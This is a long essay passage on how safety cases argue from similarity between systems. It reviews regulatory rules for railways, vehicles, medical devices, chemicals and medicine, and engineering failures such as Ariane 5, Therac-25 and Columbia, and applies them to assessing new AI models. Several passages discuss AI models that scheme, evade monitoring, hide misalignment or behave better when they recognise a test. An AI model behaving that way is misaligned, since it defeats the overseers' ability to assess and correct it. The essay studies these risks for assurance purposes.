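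Graydon and Holloway found several faults in methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. In one method, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete, but cutting confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from about 89% to 86%. Methods that take averages can give a higher result without any new evidence. If one claim has 95% confidence and another 50%, the average is 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims of 95% each raises it to 90.9%. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

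Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such results come from applying numbers to bad arguments. In their method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters. They would reject a hazard list in which they had only 0.01% confidence before doing any arithmetic. Even if they did the arithmetic, multiplying by that figure would give almost no confidence in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that splitting up a body of evidence should lower confidence in each piece, so the total in the averaging example should not jump.

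This deals with most of the counterexamples, but the new method can lower confidence when supporting evidence is added. In an example about unreachable computer code, testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two are different enough, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. If independence fails, the developer still has the 95% from testing, so the combined confidence should be at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

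The reply also doesn't answer the main complaint, because no controlled experiments or historical studies have yet shown that these numbers are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as subjective judgements, most useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points. They also point out that using words instead has its own dangers, as when officials disagreed before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion about what a "fair chance" of success meant.

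The bridge formula needs the same kind of test. With p = 0.9 and b = 0.0001, it gives a probability of just over 90%, even though the analogy is almost certainly wrong. The arithmetic is correct, because all the confidence comes from p, but a reader who sees only the final figure could easily attribute that confidence to the analogy. A developer who uses the formula should therefore report b and p separately, with the evidence for each.

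## How regulators already grade arguments from similarity

Regulators often have to judge bridge claims, though they rarely ask for a probability. A company wants to use the record of an older brake controller or solvent as evidence for a new one, and the regulator has to decide whether the two are similar enough. Several industries have written conditions for accepting such evidence. These differ in how similar the two products must be and in whether they require an explanation of why the similarity matters.

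### Railways: comparison with a reference system

The European Commission (2013) set out the railway rule in Implementing Regulation 402/2013. A company that proposes a change to a railway has to show that it has controlled the hazards. It can follow a recognised code of practice, estimate the risk directly, or compare the new system with a similar one, which the regulation calls a reference system. The reference system has to meet four conditions:

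- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will happen.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It operates under similar operational conditions.
- It operates under similar environmental conditions.

If all four hold, the hazards the reference system covers count as acceptable, and the company does not have to estimate their risks separately. The comparison applies to one hazard at a time, so an older train might serve as the reference for a door mechanism but not for the brakes.

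The old system must be one that would still qualify for approval, which stops a company from relying on the record of a system that regulators tolerate only because it is already in use. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims about AI often lack this kind of check on the baseline.

If the new system deviates from the reference system, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, using a second reference system or one of the other two methods. If it can't, it must add safety measures for the deviation. *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), from the EU's railway agency (ERA), requires a risk assessment for any new or modified element, however minor.

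The regulation doesn't define "similar", so much depends on the independent body that assesses the company's work. The wording is stricter where one assessor has to accept another's report without reopening it. The system must then operate under the same conditions, not just similar ones.

### Cars and machines: "proven in use"

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-critical electronics, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for road vehicles. A company normally complies by following the standard's development process. If a part already has a long record of use, the company can instead argue that it is "proven in use". Under the IEC 61508 definition, quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), the company must show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough that every safety function using the part reaches its required safety integrity level. These levels run from SIL 1 to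 SIL 4 in IEC 61508 and from ASIL A to ASIL D in ISO 26262, with the strictest last.

The number of hours required rests on the assumption that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). To have confidence C that the true rate is below λ, the company needs a clean record so long that it would have had a probability of only 1 − C if the rate were λ. Solving e^(−λt) = 1 − C gives

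t = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

The automotive figures come from a 2010 draft of ISO 26262, as given in Schlummer's German doctoral thesis (2012) on how carmakers can show that a part is proven in use. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* derives the industrial figures.

| Level | Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Confidence | Hours without a dangerous failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 12 million |
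| ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 70% | 120 million |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 70% | 1.2 billion |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ | 95% | 30 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 46 million |

Carmakers commonly assume that a car runs for 400 hours a year, so ASIL D requires about three million car-years without a relevant incident. A single incident roughly doubles the requirement. The 70% confidence level is still undemanding, because a part whose failure rate was exactly at the limit would have a 30% chance of meeting the requirement without an incident.

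The hours count only if the part and its surroundings stay the same in every way that affects safety. ISO 26262 requires the company to analyse changes to the part, its settings and its environment, including a new position in the car. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) traces such conditions to the statistics. The calculation works if the environment triggers hidden faults at random and is typical of the intended use, and if people can observe and record every failure. Fixing a bug usually turns the part into a different one, so its record starts again.

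The figures are less exact than they look. They assume a constant failure rate, but Schlummer objects that complex electronics often fail more early in their life. The choice of threshold is also partly a convention, and other rules set very different ones. A clause on field experience in IEC 61508 requires only 100,000 hours, spread over ten systems in different applications and at least a year, while a German nuclear rule requires ten million hours.

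A long record can also contain too little detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, and an assessor can't tell which happened from a log that records only "failure". Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can then reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the log conservatively.

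Aviation has a similar route, but few companies use it. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) gives a series of questions for deciding whether an old service record applies to a new installation. If the new environment is harsher, the company may need to run extra endurance tests. Most paths through the questions lead the company to discard the record.

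### Medical devices: substantial equivalence

In the United States, a manufacturer can often avoid full approval for a new medical device by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the manufacturer must apply at least 90 days before selling the device and wait for the agency's decision before doing so. If the agency finds the device equivalent, it goes into the same regulatory class as the predicate and faces the same requirements. Otherwise, it goes into Class III, which typically means full approval.

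The manufacturer has to show that the two devices are equivalent. The Digital Medicine Society's *510k Decision Making Flowchart* sets out the order of decisions. The devices must have the same intended use. If their technology is also the same, they are equivalent. If it differs, the FDA considers whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and if they do, the claim fails. Otherwise the manufacturer has to propose acceptable methods for studying the differences and then produce data that show equivalence. Further FDA guidance lists situations in which the data may have to come from patients, such as when laboratory tests aren't enough to show equivalence.

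The FDA doesn't let a manufacturer combine two partial matches, according to National Law Review's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on the Evaluation of 510(k) Substantial Equivalence*. The agency rejects "split predicates", where one device supplies the intended use and another the technology. One predicate may show that a joint replacement is acceptable and another that a certain alloy is, but neither shows that the alloy is acceptable in a joint.

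The weak point is the predicate, which only has to be legally on sale. This is a weaker requirement than the railway rule's, and the chain of comparisons can lead back to a type of device sold before the 1976 law that created the system. Small differences can also accumulate. If each device were 5% riskier than its predicate, a difference that might go unnoticed, the tenth successor would be 63% riskier than the original. Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known product of such a chain of comparisons.

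### Chemicals: scoring a read-across

EU law requires companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they sell. To avoid repeating animal tests, a company may predict a property of one substance from tests on another, a method toxicologists call read-across. The European Chemicals Agency published its *Read-Across Assessment Framework* to help its experts judge these predictions consistently. The framework uses "source" for the tested substance and "target" for the one being predicted, the same terms used for the two sides of an analogy.

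Similar chemical structure is necessary but never sufficient. Hexane, a common solvent, damages nerves because the body converts it into a particular toxic compound. Pentane, with one fewer carbon atom, and heptane, with one more, are far less harmful to nerves. The company therefore has to explain why the structural similarity should lead to the same toxicity. Under the framework, the explanation can be either that the body converts both substances into the same compound or that different compounds have the same type of effect.

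The agency's experts then score each part of the argument from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means acceptable with high confidence, 3 means acceptable with just sufficient confidence, 2 means not acceptable in its current form, and 1 means not acceptable. They examine the explanation, the effect of structural differences, the quality of the source data and possible bias, such as the company leaving out a similar substance with worse results. If the argument isn't good enough, the company can sometimes strengthen it with a "bridging" study, a shorter test on both substances that shows whether they behave alike.

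### Medicine: rating down for indirectness

Guideline panels in medicine use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel lowers it for any of five reasons, one of which is indirectness. Evidence is indirect if the trials had different patients, a different version of the treatment or a different outcome from the ones the panel cares about, or if no trial directly compared the two treatments. The panel lowers the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one.

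A panel advising on bird flu had good trials of antiviral drugs, but only in patients with seasonal flu. It judged that the bird flu virus might respond much less to the drugs, so it lowered its rating of the evidence from high to low. The panel could still recommend the drugs, because GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. When a disease kills a large share of patients, weak evidence of benefit may be enough to act on.

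Under GRADE, unlike the other schemes, panels normally start by assuming that a result in one group of patients applies to another unless there is a compelling reason to expect a different effect. Long experience of comparing trials across patient groups supports this assumption.

### Comparing the conditions

| Scheme | What must match | Who bears the burden | What happens to a difference | Result |
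| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railway reference system | Functions, interfaces, operation and environment | The company proposing the change | The company shows equal safety another way, or adds safety measures | Pass or fail for each hazard |
| Proven in use | The part, its settings and its surroundings | The company claiming the credit | The company shows that it doesn't affect safety, or loses the credit | Pass or fail at a chosen level |
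| 510(k) | Intended use, and either the technology or the safety questions it raises | The manufacturer | Data show equivalence, unless the difference raises different safety questions | Pass or fail |
| Read-across | Chemical structure and the reason for the shared effect | The company selling the substance | The company explains why it doesn't change the prediction | A score from 1 to 5, with 3 the lowest acceptable |
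| GRADE | Patients, treatment, comparison and outcome | The panel, which gives reasons for its rating | The panel lowers the rating if the difference is serious | One of four levels |

All five schemes limit the credit to something specific, such as a hazard, an intended use or a single toxic effect. They also require someone to explain how each difference affects the conclusion. The four schemes with an applicant allow a weak match to be made up for with more data or further analysis. GRADE has no applicant, so the panel records lower certainty until better trials appear.

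A stated mechanism is less common, and only read-across always requires one. GRADE panels rely on mechanisms when they decide whether a difference is serious, as with bird flu. The other three schemes don't need one, probably because the things they compare are so similar. If the same part goes into nearly the same car, a company can rely on the part's record without knowing why it has been reliable, just as nobody needs a theory of an AI model's behaviour to argue from the model to an exact copy. Two chemicals are different by definition, so a read-across argument has to include an explanation of why they should behave alike. A new AI model differs too much from its predecessor for an argument without a mechanism, and nobody understands either model well enough to supply one.

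### Applying the rules to a new AI model

Under the proven-in-use rules, a developer would get no credit for a predecessor. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that the software has to be identical down to the binary code, which rules out improving a model by retraining it. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that does use evidence from before a change to a self-driving car to assess the car afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. For a retrained language model, that assumption is the bridge claim, so the developer would still have to establish it.

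An unchanged model that handled a million conversations at a time would reach the 1.2 billion hours required for ASIL D in 50 days. But Schäbe and Braband's conditions would be hard to satisfy. People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so the first 50 days may not be typical of the next. The condition that people can observe every failure is even harder to meet, because hidden misalignment is by definition a failure that nobody has observed.

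The railway rule transfers better because it specifies what a company must do about a deviation. Anthropic responded to the large gap in capability between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview partly by giving its continuity argument less weight. That would not be enough under the railway rule, which would require Anthropic to show by other means that the new model was at least as safe in the respect that had changed. Anthropic's separate tests of covert abilities serve roughly this purpose.

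A general-purpose model fails the first step of the 510(k) route because it has no single intended use. The route's test for differences in technology is still useful. Under 510(k), a difference that raises a new safety question ends the comparison instead of weakening it. A new model's ability to evade monitoring that its predecessors couldn't evade would be such a difference. The ban on split predicates applies too. If one earlier model was highly capable but closely monitored, and another was weak but unmonitored, their clean records together are not evidence about a model that is both highly capable and unmonitored.

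When a company uses read-across with data on a whole series of related chemicals, toxicologists prefer to predict a value in the middle of the series, with tested substances on both sides, and are more wary of predicting one beyond the end. A developer's most capable model is always beyond the end of its series, so predictions about it from earlier models call for the same caution.

GRADE would be the easiest scheme to adopt, since it needs neither identical systems nor a known mechanism. Anthropic's experiments used deliberately misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4, which differ from the target in both model and training, so a panel might lower that evidence by two levels. The verbal grades in Anthropic's August report are already an informal version of this. But AI lacks the long experience behind GRADE's starting assumption. Until researchers have checked many times whether safety results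 carry over from one model to the next, a reviewer should presume that they don't and leave it to the developer to show otherwise.

### Is safety engineering the right model?

Borrowing these rules assumes that AI is similar enough to trains and medical devices for the rules to work, which is itself an argument from analogy. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think that much of safety engineering transfers to AI, but that AI developers have so far borrowed little beyond the name and the basic idea.

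Feakins and colleagues mostly propose changes to process. Developers would keep a log of hazards from the start of a project, try to eliminate each hazard before trying to reduce it, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. Industry standards could support the safety levels that AI companies now set for themselves, much as ISO 26262 supports the ASILs. Feakins and colleagues also outline a safety argument that covers deceptive models and models that help with weapons of mass destruction, with controls during development, at release and afterwards. They accept that some techniques won't transfer. Many quantitative methods may not work well on systems as unpredictable as language models, and mathematical proofs of correctness have been hard to use even on more modest software.

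One of their examples shows how easily an untested analogy can enter such a process. They describe research by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an implicit argument that a training method cuts the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But researchers measured those rates in test scenarios, and the remaining rate applies to real use only if the scenarios represent real use. They would not if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

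Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks safety engineering is the wrong field to start from. An aircraft has a huge number of parts, but engineers understand and can test each one, and their main problem is managing the complexity. An AI system may simply consist of a single model with some tools around it, but nobody understands the model well. The risks that companies want safety cases to address are also adversarial, since people may be trying to misuse the system or the system itself may be working against its developers. He doesn't think information security is a good starting point either, because it is also mostly about managing complexity. The precautions organisations take against hostile insiders may be a closer comparison.

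The regulations support his point about adversaries. The railway rule's examples of a system's environment include heat, shocks, vibration and electromagnetic interference, none of which involves an adversary looking for weaknesses. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and cite work on the practical difficulties of moving from one to the other.

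Shlegeris's critics reply that AI systems need not be adversaries. On their view, developers can't build a model they can trust because they don't yet know how, and the purpose of alignment research is to change that. Shlegeris has conceded that he assumed developers must treat their models as adversaries, and that a safety case could in theory avoid doing so. Hostile users would still be adversaries. Another reply is that the case for requiring safety cases doesn't depend on the comparison with aircraft. Requiring companies to show that their risks are acceptable would give them a reason to do more safety research, whatever methods they used to show it.

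Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, worries instead that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and he thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They think his criticism applies more to what AI developers have produced so far than to the original practice.

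The two sides disagree less about the rules in this comparison than about the field as a whole. Stating the bridge claim, limiting its range, explaining each difference and putting the burden on the developer are all still useful when there is an adversary. If anything, they matter more, because an adversary will look for the difference that nobody explained. But an adversary does undermine the statistics. Suppose one ordinary request in a billion triggers a dangerous fault in a model. A record of 100 million ordinary requests would have a 90% chance of being clean. An attacker who searches for the trigger may find it within days, and can then cause the failure at will. The faults no longer appear at random, so the proven-in-use formula doesn't apply, and more hours of ordinary use won't fix that. A developer can cite such a record for claims about ordinary users, but claims about attackers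 need evidence from people who tried hard to break the system.

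## Engineering failures that followed from a trusted similarity

A comparison between two systems can fail badly even when no attacker exploits it. In the five cases below, engineers, companies or doctors trusted an older system, a set of tests or an animal as a guide to something new, and a difference they had not properly examined caused the harm. A sixth case, from bridge building, shows how a long run of successes can lead to such a failure.

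### Ariane 5: software that had worked on Ariane 4

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch sequence, on 4 June 1996. It was steering by two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's motion and orientation, and their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that Ariane 5 did not need:

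1. The routine aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for the first 40 seconds or so of flight, so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but its engineers kept the routine "for commonality reasons".
2. The routine calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
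3. The software converted this number from a 64-bit format, which can hold very large values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. About 37 seconds into the sequence the number passed that limit and the conversion failed.
4. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
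5. The failed unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that the airflow tore it apart.

The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the margin.

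The board concluded that a ground test using simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the problem. The project had intended to include the real units in its full simulations, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units already qualified. The failure destroyed the rocket and its four scientific satellites, but nobody was hurt. The backup unit did not help because it guarded against random hardware faults, and both units had the same design error.

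### Therac-25: the same bug without the interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that at least three of them died as a result.

AECL adapted the Therac-25's software from the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. In both earlier machines, the computer was a convenience added to hardware that could work safely without it. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software.

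The difference mattered when an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and corrected the mistake within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the software could miss part of it and leave the machine with mismatched settings. In March 1986 this happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, to a man who was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations put his dose between 16,500 and 25,000 rads. He died five months after the treatment.

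The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, new students edited the settings in unusual ways and blew the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. Frank Borger, a physicist there, worked out the cause only after the Therac-25 accidents in Texas.

The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence about its software and hardware together, just as a closely monitored AI model's clean record is partly evidence about the monitoring. Leveson and Turner write, "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". AECL never seems to have argued explicitly that the old software was safe to reuse, and its quality assurance manager did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing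 and field use had reduced them. The FDA asked only for a 510(k) claim of equivalence.

If AECL had investigated why the Therac-20's fuses kept blowing, it might have found the bug before it removed the hardware interlocks. Finding the bug would not have prevented every accident, since a different software fault caused the overdose in January 1987. Hardware interlocks could have guarded against both faults.

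### Columbia: a damage model far outside its tests

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had estimated the damage with a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. For debris of a given shape, density and speed hitting a given tile, Crater reduces to p = kd, where p is the depth, d is the diameter of the debris and k is a constant.

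The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the conditions in which engineers had validated Crater with those in which they used it:

| Quantity | Validated range | Estimate for Columbia's foam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density, pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed, feet per second | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter, inches | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
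| Volume, cubic inches | Up to 3 | 1,200 |

Three of the five quantities were in range, but the foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. Nobody had tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the formula ignores a tile's tougher lower layer and partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests. The second reason was faulty because the tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the engineers assumed that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece of 1,200 cubic inches. The board considered Crater's precision outside its limits unknown, so the alarming result was not reliable either. It was still a good reason to look more closely at the wing, and some engineers wanted pictures of it.

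The foam had in fact hit the leading edge of the wing, which is made of a different material. The engineers had a similar formula for that material, based on 1984 tests with small cylinders of ice. It indicated that anything striking at more than 15 degrees would go through, and in one of their scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees. They judged that foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice, and did no further analysis. In July 2003 investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a leading-edge panel, and it made a hole 40 cm across, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

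NASA was also reassured by earlier flights. Foam had come off on every one without causing a disaster, and board member Steven Wallace told The Washington Times (2003) that this may have led to "success-based optimism". After a large piece came off on a flight in 2002, NASA justified flying again partly by citing 112 flights without dangerous damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, called this rationale "lousy" in an email while the shuttle was in orbit.

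The arithmetic supports her. At 95% confidence, 112 clean flights rule out only a rate of dangerous damage above about 2.6%, or one flight in 38. Even that limit is too optimistic, because most of the foam came off in small pieces. The part of the tank that shed the fatal piece had lost foam only a handful of times before. Six harmless cases would be compatible with up to a 39% chance of dangerous damage each time.

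### Metal hips: 95 ancestors and no clinical study

Most artificial hips have a metal head that turns in a plastic cup, and the plastic wears out. In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the ASR, in which both parts were metal. The ASR XL version was a total hip replacement, and the other version resurfaced the patient's own bone. According to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014), both entered the European market as "substantially equivalent" to existing implants. The FDA cleared the XL in 2008 through its own equivalence route, without a clinical study.

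Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the XL's claims of equivalence back more than five decades, through 95 devices, to three metal hips from before 1976. A surgeon's blog quotes their 2013 article at length in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018). Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three hips because patients so often needed a second operation, as RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains. The XL also combined features that had only appeared separately in earlier devices. A company could cite a recalled device as a precedent if the recall was voluntary, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

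Laboratory tests had looked reassuring because they used ideal conditions. Fisher, Al Hajjar and colleagues (2012), in *Simulation and measurement of wear in metal-on-metal bearings in vitro*, tested a resurfacing hip with a shallow cup. When they aligned the parts correctly, the joint lost less than 1 mm³ of metal per million cycles. Tilting the cup steeply raised the wear more than 20-fold, and moving the head half a millimetre off centre raised it more than 50-fold. A shift that small is common in patients, and surgeons can't see it on an X-ray.

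Researchers still disagree about which difference caused most of the harm. *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD* found that cup coverage had no significant effect in patients with the XL, and attributed the problem to the connection between the large head and the stem. Either way, the fault was in a detail that a general resemblance to older hips would not reveal. Graves told Cohen (2011), in *Out of joint*, that such implants reach the market because they "look and smell like a joint replacement".

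Warnings about the ASR came well before DePuy recalled it in August 2010. In 2005 Derek McMinn, who had a commercial interest as the designer of a rival implant, publicly criticised the shallow cup. In 2007 the Australian joint registry, which had no such interest, reported that surgeons had replaced 5.2% of ASR implants within two years, when about 1% a year is normal. By Graves's count, the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulators 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy blamed surgical technique and has denied that the device was defective.

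DePuy had sold more than 93,000 of the implants. In the British registry, about 13% of the XLs needed replacing within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. In some patients, metal debris destroyed the tissue around the joint. Johnson & Johnson offered about 8,000 American claimants a settlement estimated at $2.47 billion.

*The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* points out that manufacturers often had metal hips approved as equivalent to established ones while advertising them as better. The advertising could have been a clue that the equivalence was doubtful. A reviewer can likewise check whether an AI developer announces a leap in ability while submitting a safety case based on continuity with earlier models.

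### TGN1412: a response that monkeys did not have

In March 2006 a clinical trials unit in London gave people the antibody TGN1412, a potential treatment for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, for the first time. The antibody activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a protein called CD28 on their surface. Macaque monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, so the volunteers received a five-hundredth of that dose, 0.1 mg per kilogram. Within hours all six who received the drug were seriously ill with a runaway immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. They all survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

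The part of CD28 that the antibody binds to is the same in macaques and humans, so the main similarity was real. In 2010, Eastwood and colleagues traced the difference to memory T cells. Some of these cells in humans carry CD28 and react violently to the antibody, while the equivalent cells in macaques have lost the protein. A large safety margin allows for people being more sensitive than monkeys, but the monkeys lacked this response altogether, so the dose they tolerated could not be used to estimate the dose that would trigger it in humans.

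The people running the trial could not have looked this difference up, but they knew the drug was meant to activate human T cells. An expert group appointed by the British government later calculated that the first dose would have occupied about 90% of the CD28 receptors. The group recommended starting such drugs at the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people and leaving time between volunteers. The unit had dosed its volunteers about ten minutes apart, and waiting a few hours after the first would have spared the other five, even if nobody had understood the cause.

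### Tacoma Narrows and the stretched design

The engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker described a slower version of this process in 1977. They studied major bridge failures, including the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. They argued that in each case engineers had repeatedly extended a successful type of bridge, and that an effect too small to matter in the early examples grew with each extension until it brought a bridge down. The historian of engineering Henry Petroski later developed the idea and argued that success makes designers forget the limits of the original reasoning.

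The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge neglected how a flexible deck moves in the wind. Engineers in the 1930s were building longer and more slender suspension bridges than before, and they treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push. The Golden Gate Bridge, completed in 1937, has a main span about 47 times its width. At Tacoma Narrows the ratio was 72, and the girders that stiffened the deck were only 8 feet deep. Four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting until it collapsed.

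Engineers could have known about this danger, because wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. But the recent successful bridges were all heavier or wider, and their success drew attention away from the older failures.

The failures on Sibly and Walker's list were about 30 years apart, which Petroski linked to the time it takes a new generation of engineers to replace the old. The interval is much weaker evidence than the mechanism, because it depends on a handful of accidents the researchers selected, and a different choice of "major" failures would give different gaps.

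### Sorting the causes

Most of these failures had more than one cause:

| Cause | Where it appears | What could have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range exceeded | Ariane 5, Columbia, Tacoma Narrows | Comparing the values expected in the target with those tested in the source |
| Protective part removed | Therac-25 | Finding out how often the old protection had been needed |
| Source record misread | Therac-25, Columbia, metal hips | Asking why the source had caused no harm, or whether it had |
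| Small differences accumulated along a chain | Metal hips, Tacoma Narrows | Comparing the newest system with the first, as well as with the one before |
| Mechanism absent from the source | TGN1412 | Testing the target itself, cautiously |

A reviewer can check for the first four causes largely from records, if someone has kept them. The last is harder to check for because even perfect knowledge of the source would not reveal it. For example, testing TGN1412 on more monkeys would not have shown that it was dangerous to humans.

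### The successes that nobody investigates

These cases are on the list because they failed. An unexamined difference played a part in all of them, but that does not show how often unexamined differences lead to accidents, because inquiries rarely look at the ones that do no harm. The Columbia board found one that few people would have heard of if the shuttle had landed safely. NASA had certified the shuttle's bolt catchers, which trap the bolts when the boosters separate, by extrapolating from "similar but not identical" ones without testing the flight hardware, Spaceflight Now reported. The board blamed the foam for the accident, not the bolt catchers.

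Judging an approval route by its failures requires knowing what share of all devices took that route. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113 recalls of medical devices between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA saw a risk of serious harm or death. The equivalence route had cleared 71% of the recalled devices, but according to Cohen, about 90% of all devices reached the American market that way, so devices cleared by equivalence were under-represented among the recalls. This doesn't show that the route is safer, because the riskiest types of device are supposed to go through full approval.

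A metal hip could resemble a successful one and still have very different results. *The role of femoral head size in metal-on-metal hip arthroplasty* followed 3,813 metal hips in an Italian registry for an average of 12 years. Of those with small heads, 178 out of 1,625 failed (11%), as did 265 out of 2,188 with large heads (12%). These rates are worse than those of other types of hip, but far better than the ASR XL's 13% in five years. An early study of McMinn's Birmingham hip, which resembles the ASR resurfacing, found one failure in 440 over about three years.

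Drug testing has the best data on how often a trusted similarity fails. In 2000, Olson and colleagues examined 150 drugs with known toxic effects in people and found that animal tests had shown a matching effect for 71% of the toxicities. But they included only drugs that had harmed people, so their figure can't show how far to trust a clean animal result. In 2017, Monticello and colleagues published a comparison of animal and human results for 182 drugs, which does show this. When the animal tests were clean, the human results were also clean in 86% of comparisons.

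That is weaker support than it sounds, because most human results were clean anyway. Monticello and colleagues also reported that animal tests caught 48% of human toxicities and were clean in 84% of the cases with no human toxicity. These figures imply that about 80% of all the human results were clean, so a clean animal test raised the probability of a clean human result only to about 86%, a likelihood ratio of 0.84 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.6. The figures probably understate the value of animal tests, because doctors choose human doses partly to avoid the harm those tests reveal. Even so, animal tests missed about half of the human toxicities that did appear, so the monkey tests' failure to predict the reaction to TGN1412 was unusual mainly because the reaction was so severe.

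Hindsight is a separate problem from selection. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a little-known historical conflict had ended. They rated that outcome as more predictable than people who hadn't been told did, even when he asked them to ignore what he had told them. The Ariane board made some allowance for hindsight when it called the reasons for leaving the real units out of the simulations "technically valid" and noted that reviews had caught thousands of other potential failures.

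One safeguard is to check what had been written down before the accident. Crater's limits were on record, and so were Ariane 5's planned trajectory and what happened to the three early hips. The Therac-20's blown fuses were known in Chicago, but nobody had connected them with the software. The difference between human and macaque T cells was not known. It is fair to criticise the Columbia analysis for missing a comparison, but the TGN1412 trial is better criticised for giving the drug to six people at once when nobody could rule out such a difference.

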